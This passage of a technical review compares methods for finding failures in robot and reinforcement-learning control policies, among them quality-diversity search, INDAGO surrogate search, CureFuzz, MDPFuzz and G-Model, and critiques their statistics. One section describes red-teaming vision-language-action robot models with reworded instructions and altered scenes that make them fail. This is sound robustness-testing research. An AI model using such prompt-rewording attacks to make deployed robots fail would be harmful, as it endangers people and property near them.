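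Some of the weaknesses may rarely matter in a match. The search starts with players placed at random on the pitch, which seldom happens in real play, and regret does not measure how realistic a position is. The search also takes a lot of computation. A run of 5,000 rounds took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor. If each reference policy needed its own run for each of the three random seeds, the total would be about 1,300 processor-days.

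### Robots that follow written instructions

Since then, researchers have applied quality-diversity search to vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, such as "push coke can". These models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement, but a tester can treat them as policies in the same way. Two studies from overlapping teams at the University of Southern California used the method, one to vary the instruction and the other to vary the scene.

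Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, searched for wordings that make a robot fail. Their grid has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as slang, rare vocabulary or needless adverbs. A language model rewrites a stored instruction in a chosen style, the robot attempts the task several times, and the search scores the wording by

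p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of successful attempts. The score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails, so the search avoids instructions that nobody could follow. One robot that could push a can on request failed when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

The search filled 97% of the cells on one set of tasks and 91% on another, while two other methods filled between 33% and 39%. This comparison favours the search, because only the search targets each of the eight styles by name. Its advantage is smaller on measures that do not depend on the styles. Its instructions differed more in meaning than those from the other methods, but all three methods were about equally varied by a standard measure of shared words and phrases.

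*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that the method adds variety, because it includes the comparison missing from the lander and football studies. Its search, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction fixed and changes 25 numbers that describe the scene, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and the colour of the table. If the scene no longer matches the instruction, for example because a bowl has moved away from the plate it should be next to, a repair step moves the objects back just far enough to restore the match.

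Q-DEG takes its descriptor from the network's last layer, whose activity it records before the robot's first action. It reduces that activity to two numbers, which place the scene in a 100-by-100 grid. The network initially reacts differently to scenes in different cells. The tester therefore needs no expert knowledge of the task, but the two numbers capture only about half of the variation in the recorded activity.

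Q-DEG draws new scenes from a bell curve over the 25 numbers and shifts the curve towards scenes that score well. A scene's score is its failure rate P minus a threshold t for its cell. The threshold starts at 0 and rises after each visit:

new t = 0.9t + 0.1 × (the larger of P and t)

A scene with a failure rate of 0.75 scores 0.75 if it is the first in its cell. The second such scene in the same cell scores 0.675, the third 0.61 and the eleventh 0.26. This gradually steers the search away from kinds of failure it has already found many times.

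The robot attempts each scene four times. If all four attempts fail, Q-DEG sets the failure rate to zero, because the scene may be impossible and would then provide no successful run to learn from. This rule also rejects many scenes that are hard but possible. For example, a robot that succeeds at a scene one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing all four attempts.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random changes to the scene and with the same kind of bell-curve search aimed only at failure. Each method had 3,200 attempts on each of three robot models, and all three models succeeded over 96% of the time in the standard scenes. On two models, the failure-only search found about as many qualifying scenes as Q-DEG, but they were less varied, clustering around a few arrangements. On the third and most robust model, Q-DEG found both more scenes and more varied ones. A larger number of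 failures therefore cannot explain Q-DEG's greater variety, at least on the first two models.

The measure of variety is also independent of the search. Zhao and colleagues used a separate image-recognition network to convert the opening view of each scene into a list of features, then averaged the distances between all pairs. Unlike a count of filled cells, this average does not automatically rise with the number of failures. But it measures input diversity, or how different the scenes look, so two scenes with different tables and lighting could count as varied even if the arm missed the bowl in exactly the same way in both.

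This kind of variety is easy to get if the robot is allowed to fail a scene every time. When Zhao and colleagues sampled scenes uniformly from the whole permitted range, the scenes were diverse, but the robots failed so consistently that few scenes produced both successes and failures. The averages for the three models were 0, 29 and 179 out of about 800 scenes each. Q-DEG, by contrast, finds varied scenes near the limit of what the robot can do.

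The team then retrained each model on its own successful runs from the scenes each search had found. The fairest comparison between Q-DEG and the failure-only search uses the difficult scenes produced by random changes, since neither search had generated them. On these, the models retrained with Q-DEG's scenes succeeded more often than those retrained with the failure-only search's scenes, by 11, 9 and 5 percentage points. On the failure-only search's own scenes, Q-DEG was ahead on two models and 11 points behind on the third. Retraining also lowered each model's success rate in the standard scenes, by between 2 and 7 points with Q-DEG and by more with the failure-only search.

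## INDAGO-Nexus: searching for failure and variety together

Quality-diversity searches run the policy on every candidate test, which is why the football search took more than a week. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, avoids most of these runs. It trains a small neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict from a starting configuration whether the policy will fail. It then uses the surrogate to guide the search and simulates only the configurations that look most likely to fail. INDAGO-Nexus, by Bartlett and colleagues, also searches for tests that differ from those already chosen.

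### Learning from the training record

Training a policy produces a record of thousands of episodes, each with a starting configuration and an outcome. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on such records and found failures with 198 times fewer samples on one task and 3,100 times fewer on another. The simplest way to use a predictor is to draw many random configurations and run the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. INDAGO instead alters configurations step by step to raise that predicted chance.

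In its parking task, a policy has to steer a car into a target spot in a 20-spot car park without hitting parked cars or running out of time. A configuration specifies the target spot, the car's heading (as a fraction of a full turn), the occupied spots and the car's position. The predictor receives these as 24 numbers and returns a number between 0 and 1.

Biagiola and Tonella discarded the first half of the parking record, because a policy that has just begun to learn fails almost anywhere. They also gave failures more weight in training, in inverse proportion to their share of the record. If 100 of 10,000 episodes are failures, each failure counts 99 times as much as a pass.

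The predictor was still weak. On parking episodes held back from its training, only 24% of the configurations it flagged were failures, and it flagged only 17% of all failures. The driving predictor was about as weak, while the one for a simulated humanoid did better, at 62% and 48% respectively. A weak predictor can help when failures are rare. In 100 parking tests, random testing found one failure on average, while testing the highest-scoring configurations from large random samples found 13.

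Many of the recorded outcomes are also out of date, because the policy keeps learning after each episode. *DreamTest* reran 4,547 configurations from a parking record with the finished policy. About 120 had originally failed, but 71 of those passed in the rerun, and 20 that had originally passed failed. A predictor trained on such a record partly learns weaknesses that the policy no longer has. Accuracy figures based on the old outcomes do not show how well the predictor identifies the finished policy's failures.

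When the training record had very few failures, Biagiola and Tonella instead trained the predictor on how close each episode came to failure, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. In a driving experiment with only 13 usable failures in the training record, this version found 10 failures per 100 tests, compared with 3 for the pass-or-fail predictor. For parking, they used episode length, which worked no better than pass or fail, probably because a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its spot.

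### Choosing what to change

Suppose the car starts in the middle of the car park with heading 0, its target is spot 20, and spots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19 are occupied. An early version of the policy failed this test, but the finished one passes. A random mutation might move a parked car nowhere near the route, which would not change the result.

Saliency-guided mutation uses the predictor to choose a more promising change. For each parameter xᵢ it calculates

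∂f/∂xᵢ

which is how quickly the failure prediction f rises as that parameter increases. It then changes the parameter with the largest value, ignoring the sign, in the direction that raises f. Suppose f is 0.30 and the largest derivative is 0.8, for the heading. Rotating the car by a quarter turn would then raise the prediction to about 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.50. The policy now has to turn the car before it can enter the spot, and it may do that badly.

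INDAGO can use this mutation in two kinds of search. Hill climbing makes several altered copies of one configuration, moves to the copy with the highest prediction and repeats. A genetic algorithm evolves a population of configurations and also swaps parts between them. Both can start from failures in the training record, and each ends by proposing one configuration to simulate.

The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests. Both INDAGO searches used saliency-guided mutation and started from recorded failures.

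| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction in a random sample | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Rerunning recorded failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

On parking, rerunning old failures exposed more failures than either search. The total for a search that starts from recorded failures may also include some of those failures unchanged. The search was more clearly useful on the humanoid, where rerunning old failures was no better than random testing.

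Biagiola and Tonella also checked that the failures were avoidable. They continued training each policy on the configurations where it failed, and it learned to pass them, so they did not need a second policy to show that those configurations could be passed.

The genetic algorithm found more failures, but those found by hill climbing were more varied. In the driving task, the normalised entropy of the failing trajectories was 87% for hill climbing and 13% for the genetic algorithm. Biagiola and Tonella therefore recommend hill climbing. This variety was a by-product, though, since neither search rewards a configuration for being different.

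### Two goals and a knee

INDAGO-Nexus gives each candidate two scores without running the policy: its predicted chance of failure and its distance from the tests already in an archive. In this example, the archive contains the parking test described above, and a search produces five candidates. The scores are invented, and the distances are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Candidate | Change from the archived test | Predicted failure | Distance |
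|---|---|---|---|
| A | car turned slightly | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| B | car turned to face the other way | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| C | car turned round, new target spot | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| D | as C, with most parked cars removed | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| E | parked cars rearranged | 0.70 | 0.50 |

One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. B dominates E. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, because in any pair, the one that is better on one score is worse on the other. These four form the Pareto front.

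The tool still has to pick one of them to simulate. One rule is to take the end of the front with the highest predicted failure, which is A, a near-copy of the archived test. The other is to take the knee, the point where the front bends most sharply and any further gain on one score means a large loss on the other. A common way to find the knee is to rescale both scores so that the two ends of the front become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and choose the point with the largest sum. A and D each have a sum of 1, C has 1.27 and B has 1.51, so B is the knee. Its predicted failure is 0.07 lower than A's, but its distance is much larger. Once chosen, B joins the archive, and the next search has to move away from it too.

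The distance measure affects which tests count as different. If the tool used straight-line distance between unscaled parking configurations, moving the target from spot 1 to spot 20 would count as 19, while turning the car to face the other way would count as only 0.5, even though the turn may be much harder for the policy. Bartlett and colleagues tried straight-line distance and a version of it based on principal component analysis. They combined each with both selection rules and with two evolutionary algorithms, NSGA-II and AGE-MOEA, which made eight versions of the tool.

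### Fifty runs on three tasks

The main comparison is between INDAGO's genetic algorithm and AGE-MOEA with straight-line distance and the knee rule, each run 50 times on each task. The table gives medians, with times apparently in seconds. "Kinds" are clusters of failing trajectories, which the paper calls unique failures.

| Task and tool | Kinds | Input entropy | Output entropy | Time to first failure |
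|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, INDAGO-Nexus | 7 | 64% | 62% | 123 |
| Parking, INDAGO | 5 | 0% | 49% | 151 |
| Humanoid, INDAGO-Nexus | 1 | 0% | 0% | 96 |
| Humanoid, INDAGO | 1 | 29% | 0% | 151 |
| Driving, INDAGO-Nexus | 5.5 | 57% | 72% | 1,072 |
| Driving, INDAGO | 3 | 62% | 34% | 3,252 |

The parking result is the best evidence for the second objective. INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (10 against 14.5), but they fell into more clusters, so the extra variety cannot be a by-product of finding more failures, as it could be on the lunar lander. The number of clusters is still fragile. If a run finds 10 failures in 7 clusters, at least four of those clusters contain only one failure, so the clustering is close to putting every failure in its own cluster.

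In the driving task, INDAGO-Nexus found 83% more kinds of failure than INDAGO, a statistically significant difference, but its results varied widely between runs. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results, was 6 kinds, which was more than the median. For output entropy, the range was almost 80 percentage points. Since entropy cannot exceed 100%, at least a quarter of the runs must have scored about 20% or less, with most of their failures in one cluster. A tester who ran the tool only once could easily get such a result.

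Bartlett and colleagues conclude that their tool increases both input and output diversity on parking and driving. On driving, however, its input entropy was slightly lower than INDAGO's, though not significantly. This is surprising because the second objective rewards distance between starting configurations, but distance and entropy are different measures. A search could place its tests far apart and still have most of its failures in one part of the configuration space.

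On the humanoid, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of one failure and INDAGO two, which is too few to compare their variety.

### What the times measure

The paper defines time to failure as the average time needed to find the first failing test, and reports reductions of 18% on parking, 36% on the humanoid and 67% on driving. INDAGO's times do not look like times to a first failure. They were 150.53 on parking and 150.50 on the humanoid, although INDAGO found about seven times as many failures on parking. Their interquartile ranges across 50 runs were only 0.03 and 0.01. Times to a first failure would vary much more, because some runs would find a failure on their first test and others would need several.

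A fixed time limit would explain the pattern. In the original INDAGO experiments, each search had 5 seconds on parking and the humanoid, and 30 seconds on driving. INDAGO-Nexus instead stops a search early when it no longer improves. The reductions therefore probably reflect shorter searches, which save computing time, but they do not show that the searches were better at reaching a failure. The team also ran some of the driving versions on a considerably faster computer, so differences in time between those versions may partly reflect the hardware.

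### Is the knee always the better choice?

Bartlett and colleagues say that the knee rule gives consistently better diversity than choosing the highest predicted failure. Their parking results clearly support this. With the distance based on principal component analysis, the knee rule found a median of 7 kinds, compared with 4 for the other rule, whichever evolutionary algorithm they used.

On driving, the order was reversed. The highest-prediction rule found a median of 6 kinds in all four pairings of algorithm and distance measure, against 5 or 5.5 for the knee rule, and had higher input entropy each time. The difference in kinds is small next to an interquartile range of 6 or more, so it does not show that the knee rule is worse for driving. It still contradicts the word "consistently". On the humanoid, both rules found one kind with straight-line distance, and the paper gives no result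 for the knee rule with the other distance measure.

The reversal may have occurred because the rule that finds more failures has more chances to find them in different clusters, though nobody has tested this. On parking, the knee rule found 10 failures and the highest-prediction rule found 7. If the predictor is confidently wrong about some region, a search that always follows the highest prediction can keep returning there, while the knee rule pushes it elsewhere. On driving, the highest-prediction rule found 34 to 50 failures, depending on the version, and the knee rule found about 30.

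### Better predictors and other baselines

Bartlett and colleagues compared INDAGO-Nexus with INDAGO's genetic algorithm because it had found the most failures in the original study. This made it hard to beat on the number of failures but easy to beat on variety. In the original parking experiment, the genetic algorithm had an input entropy of 2%, compared with 93% for hill climbing. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the INDAGO-Nexus study, because the two studies clustered different sets of failures, but hill climbing would have been the natural baseline for testing the claim that INDAGO-Nexus finds more variety.

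A better predictor can also increase variety without a second objective. Montero González (2025), in *Surrogate Reloaded*, kept INDAGO's genetic algorithm and replaced its predictor with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. Over 50 parking runs, the average number of failures rose from 15 to 19. The share of output clusters containing at least one failure rose from 43% to 76%, and output entropy rose from 22% to 51%, although the starting configurations were hardly more varied.

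The good results may not be due entirely to the Bayesian method. Montero González tried ten versions of the new predictor in the search, and eight of them found fewer failures than the original predictor's average of 15. He then chose the best version for the 50 runs. Those runs confirm that this particular predictor works well, but not that Bayesian predictors generally do.

*DreamTest* provides an independent comparison on parking that includes the coverage-guided fuzzer MDPFuzz. Each method proposed 50 tests, and a failure counted only if its configuration did not match a recorded failure.

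| Method | New failures in 50 tests |
|---|---|
| INDAGO-Nexus | 5.7 |
| INDAGO's genetic algorithm, one predictor | 5.4 |
| INDAGO's hill climbing, one predictor | 4.8 |
| INDAGO's genetic algorithm, average of ten predictors | 11.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 0.5 |
| MDPFuzz without coverage guidance | 0.7 |
| Random testing | 0.5 |

INDAGO-Nexus and the single-predictor searches performed about equally well, given that each method's results varied by about two failures from run to run. Averaging ten predictors doubled the genetic algorithm's score, a far larger gain than adding the second objective. *DreamTest* improved the predictor differently, by training it to predict the episode step by step before predicting the outcome. Hill climbing with an average of ten such models found 14.5 new failures.

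The searches with predictors found roughly ten times as many new failures as MDPFuzz, but this is weak evidence about coverage guidance itself. The predictors had learned from thousands of training episodes, while MDPFuzz started with no information and had only 50 tests, far fewer than it used just to fill its pool in the replication. The table also counts failures without sorting them into kinds. The original INDAGO-Nexus experiments cannot show how coverage guidance affects the variety of failures, because both tools in them search for failures and neither uses coverage. They support only the conclusion that, on parking, adding distance to a failure search produced fewer but more varied failures. To compare this approach with coverage guidance, a researcher could keep the predictor and replace the distance score with a measure of unfamiliar behaviour, then compare the kinds of failure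 in equal-sized samples.

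## Six testing methods compared under one time budget

The INDAGO-Nexus experiments left out coverage guidance, and most other studies compare a new method with only one or two older ones. In a broader comparison published in July 2026, Kang and colleagues used six methods to test the same three policies for 12 hours each. Earlier sections explained MDPFuzz, quality-diversity search and random testing. The other three methods, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and G-Model, each look for novelty in a different way.

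### CureFuzz: novelty as prediction error

CureFuzz compares two small neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to imitate it. If their outputs for a state s are T(s) and P(s), the novelty of that state is the prediction error

‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

Suppose a lander touches down while spinning fast, and the error averages 1.5 over the episode. After the second network has been trained on dozens of similar landings, the average might be 0.1.

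He and colleagues use the novelty score in two places. A passing test case enters the pool if its novelty exceeds a threshold or if its reward is lower than its parent's. The search then picks a test case to mutate with probability proportional to its energy,

energy = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

where r is the reward, i is the novelty, and d is how far the final state moves after a tiny change to the start. The weights α, β and γ can decide which test cases the search prefers, as two invented cases show:

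| Test case | r | i | d | Energy with weights 1, 1, 1 | Energy with weights 5, 0.01, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward, familiar | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| High reward, unfamiliar | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

The search picks the unfamiliar case more than twice as often as the familiar one when the weights are equal, but picks the familiar one more often with the weights in the last column. Lin and colleagues used the last column's weights in their own experiments. They found no weights in the paper, so they consulted the program's code. With β at 0.01, novelty hardly affects which case the search picks unless the prediction errors are very large, although it still affects which cases enter the pool.

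He et al. also ran CureFuzz without its novelty score, a comparison needed to separate the score's effect from that of the selection rule. The table gives the number of failures in 12 hours, averaged over five runs.

| Policy under test | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
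| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| Walking robot | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

Removing the novelty score reduced the number of failures on every task, by between 44% and 84%. This is much better evidence for novelty guidance than the replication of MDPFuzz provided. Whether the score also made the failures more varied is less clear. On the first CARLA policy, using the score produced 6.4 times as many failures, but they filled just over three times as many cells of a fine grid (89 compared with 27).

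The comparison with MDPFuzz is weaker because He and colleagues reused the original program and did not include random testing. When Mazouni and colleagues replicated the MDPFuzz study, they found errors in that program that affected the walker and Coop Navi.

### SeqDivFuzz: stopping familiar episodes early

SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, checks whether an episode is new while it is still running, whereas other fuzzers wait until it ends. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the fuzzer compares the current sequence of states with a sample of reference trajectories, called golden sequences, and stops the episode if the sequence is too similar to them.

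A Siamese network makes the comparison by passing two inputs through copies of the same layers and measuring how far apart the outputs are. SeqDivFuzz takes a vote across several comparisons to decide whether to stop.

Stopping a walker's 300-step episode after 100 steps saves the fuzzer two thirds of the simulation. This saves time overall only if the comparison takes less time than simulating the remaining steps. Stopping early can also hide failures, because two robots may walk identically for 100 steps before one trips over an obstacle that the other did not face.

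### G-Model: generating tests with a diffusion model

G-Model trains a neural network to produce new test cases instead of mutating stored ones. *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to real examples, and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and turn it into a new example step by step.

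For a driving policy, the examples are starting configurations, such as the positions of the cars. A network that has learned what ordinary configurations look like should produce plausible ones, and Li and colleagues say this keeps the test cases valid. They then steer the network towards configurations whose episodes end in unfamiliar states.

Using only the final state makes novelty easy to calculate but discards the rest of the episode. All of Search 1's failures in the invented lander example ended at the same crater edge, so the second and third faults would not count as new under this measure.

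The generator does not always produce valid tests. Lin and colleagues found that it failed to converge in training, as other users had also reported. It also proposed configurations outside the allowed range, which they moved to the nearest point on the boundary, following Li and colleagues' own remedy. This could explain why He and colleagues found that many of G-Model's failures in Coop Navi began with the agents near the edge of the permitted area.

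### Twelve hours on three tasks

Kang and colleagues ran each method five times on each task, on the same hardware and with the settings its developers recommended. For the hill-climbing car, the methods began with 10,000 test cases and changed only the starting position. For the walker, they began with 1,000 and changed 15 numbers that describe the ground. For the CARLA car, they began with 100 and changed 63 numbers that cover the route, the weather and other vehicles. A failure counted only if a second, more reliable policy avoided it.

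| Method | Failures, hill-climbing car | Failures, walker | Failures, CARLA | Tests run, walker | Failures per 100 tests, walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 359,301 | 3.3 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 444,764 | 1.8 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 131,919 | 5.6 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 100,906 | 1.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 87,379 | 1.1 |
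| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 7,413 | 1.3 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on average in all three tasks, but its lead is clear only on the walker. On the hill-climbing car it found 2% more failures than random testing, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. On CARLA its results varied widely across five runs. The 95% confidence interval for its true average is about 90 to 490 failures, and random testing's 157 is well inside that range.

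Kang and colleagues nevertheless report a statistically significant lead for MDPFuzz over every other method. They give each method a single grade, which presumably pools the three tasks. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 from five pairs of runs, so no single task could have reached their 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. The large difference on the walker may account for much of the pooled result.

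The last two columns show why random testing did so well. Each walker test took about 0.1 seconds with random testing and more than 0.3 seconds with quality-diversity search. Quality-diversity search was three times as likely to find a failure per test, but it ran less than a third as many tests. Given 131,919 tests each, random testing would have found about 2,400 failures and MDPFuzz about 4,400, compared with 7,330 for quality-diversity search.

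A random test on CARLA took about 18 seconds, so the methods' own calculations added little time by comparison, and all six ran between about 1,900 and 2,400 tests. The slow simulator therefore removed random testing's advantage in speed, which is a simpler explanation for its weaker results there than the one Kang and colleagues give. They attribute those results to the size of the search space and say that guidance becomes critical as tasks get more complex. But random tests exposed a failure on CARLA almost four times as often as on the walker, so failures were easier to find by chance. The time one episode takes may therefore be a better guide to choosing a method than the number of dimensions.

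### Counts that depend on when a method stops

CureFuzz started with 1,000 test cases and found exactly 1,000 walker failures in all five runs. The program probably retires each starting case after its first failure and stops when none are left. Kang and colleagues say that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz limit how long they keep each case, and that both ended early, within four hours on the hill-climbing car and eight on the walker. The CureFuzz algorithm that He and colleagues published, however, never retires a case and searches for the full 12 hours.

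CureFuzz's total on the walker therefore seems to reflect a built-in limit more than the number of failures it could find. The limit may also lower its success rate per test, because CureFuzz has to keep mutating the starting cases that are furthest from any failure. Even so, it found 1,000 failures in up to eight hours, and random testing would have found about 5,000 in that time. *Learning from the Test*, which appeared a month after the comparison, still adopted CureFuzz as the state-of-the-art method for finding crashes.

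Early stopping also makes one of the two efficiency scores misleadingly low. Kang and colleagues plot the number of failures found against time and measure the area under the curve, which rewards finding failures early. CureFuzz scored 1,474 on the walker. If its count had stayed at 1,000 for the last four hours, those hours alone would have added 4,000, so the calculation must end when the method stops.

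For methods that ran for the full 12 hours, the area is useful because it also reflects their earlier results. On the walker, quality-diversity search finished behind random testing but had the larger area, 54,275 against 48,439. It must have been ahead for part of the session, so a tester with less time might rank the two the other way round.

The other efficiency score, mutations per failure, apparently counts the successive changes that separate a failure from its original test case, not all the tests the search ran. On the hill-climbing car, this score is about one for MDPFuzz and nearly 1,000 for G-Model. The gap in total tests per failure is much smaller, with 76 for MDPFuzz and 204 for G-Model.

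### Which version of MDPFuzz won

MDPFuzz's result is evidence for coverage guidance only if the version Kang and colleagues ran still used that guidance. They call it the "updated version" and do not say whether it includes the coverage model, but several details suggest that it does not. They chose this version because the replication had found that simpler searches often outperform coverage guidance, and they credit its success to "lightweight" guidance that adds very little computation.

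Its speed is the strongest evidence. In measurements by He and colleagues, the original MDPFuzz took 0.97 seconds to choose and evaluate a test on the walker, not counting the simulation, so no more than about 45,000 tests would fit into 12 hours. Kang and colleagues' version ran 359,301 on a processor of the same generation. It took only 0.02 seconds longer per test than random testing, an increase of 24%, whereas coverage more than doubled the running time on the walker in the replication by Mazouni and colleagues.

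The winner was therefore almost certainly a search guided by low rewards and sensitive starts, with no preference for unfamiliar trajectories. This fits the replication, in which the coverage-free version did at least as well with the same number of tests. It also explains how MDPFuzz could find 11,945 walker failures in these experiments but only 126 in He and colleagues'. Part of the increase comes from running many more tests in the same time, which a fuzzer can do without coverage. The lack of coverage guidance also means that the comparison cannot show whether a search for variety finds failures that a coverage-guided MDPFuzz misses.

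### How many kinds of failure

The input diversity score is the number of clusters of failing starts, and the output score is the number of clusters of failing trajectories. The lowest reported score is two. Each cell lists the input score first.

| Method | Hill-climbing car | Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
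| Quality-diversity search | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |

No method leads on both kinds of diversity on either the walker or CARLA. On the walker, quality-diversity search has the highest output score, but random testing is only 0.6 clusters behind, and each method's score varied by more than two clusters between runs. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that quality-diversity search finds more kinds of fall than random testing. Both methods found about three more clusters than MDPFuzz, from fewer failures. This may be because MDPFuzz narrowed its search by returning to promising starts, not because quality-diversity search broadened its own.

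Kang and colleagues conclude instead that SeqDivFuzz "excel[s] at uncovering diverse crash behaviors". They support this by writing that it has the highest output diversity on the walker, with a score of 8. However, their table lists the 8 under input diversity and gives its output score as 2.0, the minimum. The table is probably right, because elsewhere in the paper they describe SeqDivFuzz's input diversity as high and its output diversity as low. Their statistical grades also put it in the lower of two groups for output diversity, below random testing, quality-diversity search and G-Model. For input diversity, all six methods share a single group, so SeqDivFuzz's high scores may be due to chance. On the walker, those scores had a standard deviation of about six clusters.

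The number of failures may affect the walker scores too. The three methods with more than 7,000 failures have output scores of 13 or more, while the three with 1,050 or fewer all score 2.0. A larger sample can reveal small clusters that a smaller one would miss. To check, a researcher could draw 1,000 of random testing's 8,026 failures and cluster them again. If the score fell from 15.8 to about 2, most of the apparent difference in variety would come from sample size. The check would not work for SeqDivFuzz, which found so few failures that it could be compared only with a very small sample.

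The CARLA results are better evidence that searching for novelty helps. G-Model found more clusters there than random testing (10.4 against 6.2) from a similar number of failures (188 against 157), as a search for unfamiliar final states should. This is still one result from five runs, and the best of five methods compared with random testing is likely to look somewhat better than it is. MDPFuzz found the most failures on CARLA but the fewest clusters, so finding more failures does not always mean finding more clusters.

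### Whether the methods find different failures

Kang and colleagues also compared the starting configurations ("initial seeds") that led to failures under each method and found almost no overlap. They conclude that the methods explore different regions and expose different kinds of crash, and they advise testers to combine the methods.

Chance alone would produce almost no overlap. The walker has about 1.07 billion possible courses. If the policy fails on 1.8% of them, there are about 19 million failing courses. Two methods that drew 11,945 and 8,026 of these completely at random would share only

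11,945 × 8,026 / 19,000,000 ≈ 5

courses. The actual search space may be smaller, if the generator forbids some arrangements, or larger, if the numbers vary continuously. On the hill-climbing car, the only thing that varies is a position on the slope. Two methods could find thousands of failures on the same short stretch without ever starting the car at exactly the same point.

CureFuzz's results are hard to reconcile with another possible reading, that Kang and colleagues traced each failure back to the starting pool that all the methods shared. If CureFuzz's 1,000 walker failures came from 1,000 different members of the pool, they would cover the whole pool and overlap with every other method's failures.

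Comparing two runs of the same method would be a useful check. If two runs of random testing overlap as little as random testing and MDPFuzz do, the low overlap is not evidence of a difference between the methods. A researcher could also pool the failures from all methods, cluster the trajectories, and count how many clusters only one method reached.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that the walker failures have a lot in common. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the last 25 steps before a crash, using failures from one method at a time. The classifiers were 93% to 100% accurate on failures from the other methods. This counts against the claim that each method exposes its own kind of crash behaviour. The crashes could still have separate causes, because a robot that is about to fall probably looks unusual whatever caused the fall.

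Combining methods may still make sense because their diversity scores differ from task to task. But the near-zero overlap does not show how many more kinds of failure a tester would find by combining them.

### Trying the hardest tests first

Every method in the comparison except random testing uses results from earlier episodes to choose later tests. Lin and colleagues' Prior Random Testing instead spreads test cases evenly over the allowed range and starts with the ones a person expects to be hardest, without using the policy's behaviour.

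Suppose a test case is a number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The midpoint of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours, while 1 is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, so the method picks 1 next and then 0.5. Points at the edge tend to come early because they have a neighbour on only one side.

When a test case consists of several numbers, the method finds the number with the widest gap between existing tests and sets its value first, within that gap. It then keeps only the existing tests close to that value and looks for the widest gap in the remaining numbers. For example, with two numbers and 100 existing tests, it keeps about the 10 closest. This avoids searching the whole space for the emptiest point, which takes too much computation when there are many dimensions. A small random shift keeps the choices from being completely predictable.

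Edges are a good place to start when the hardest tests are extreme. A lander with a strong sideways push or a cart whose pole already leans is difficult to control. The hill-climbing car is the exception because its hardest start, at rest near the bottom of the valley, is in the middle of the range. For the car, Lin and colleagues swap the middle and the edges. In a range from 0 to 1, the method's 0 and 1 both become 0.5, and its 0.5 becomes an edge.

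A method that starts with the hardest tests could begin with impossible ones. Lin and colleagues checked that the hardest tests in each range had solutions, and for three of the four tasks they published policies that pass all the tests the policies under test failed.

They then measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure. The policies controlled a cart that balances a pole, a lunar lander, a hill-climbing car and a simulated humanoid with 47 starting values, and each policy failed fewer than 0.3% of random tests. The table shows averages over 20 runs. The last row gives the number of tests random testing should need on average, calculated from each policy's failures in 100,000 random tests.

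| Method | Cart and pole | Lander | Hill-climbing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing, expected | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |

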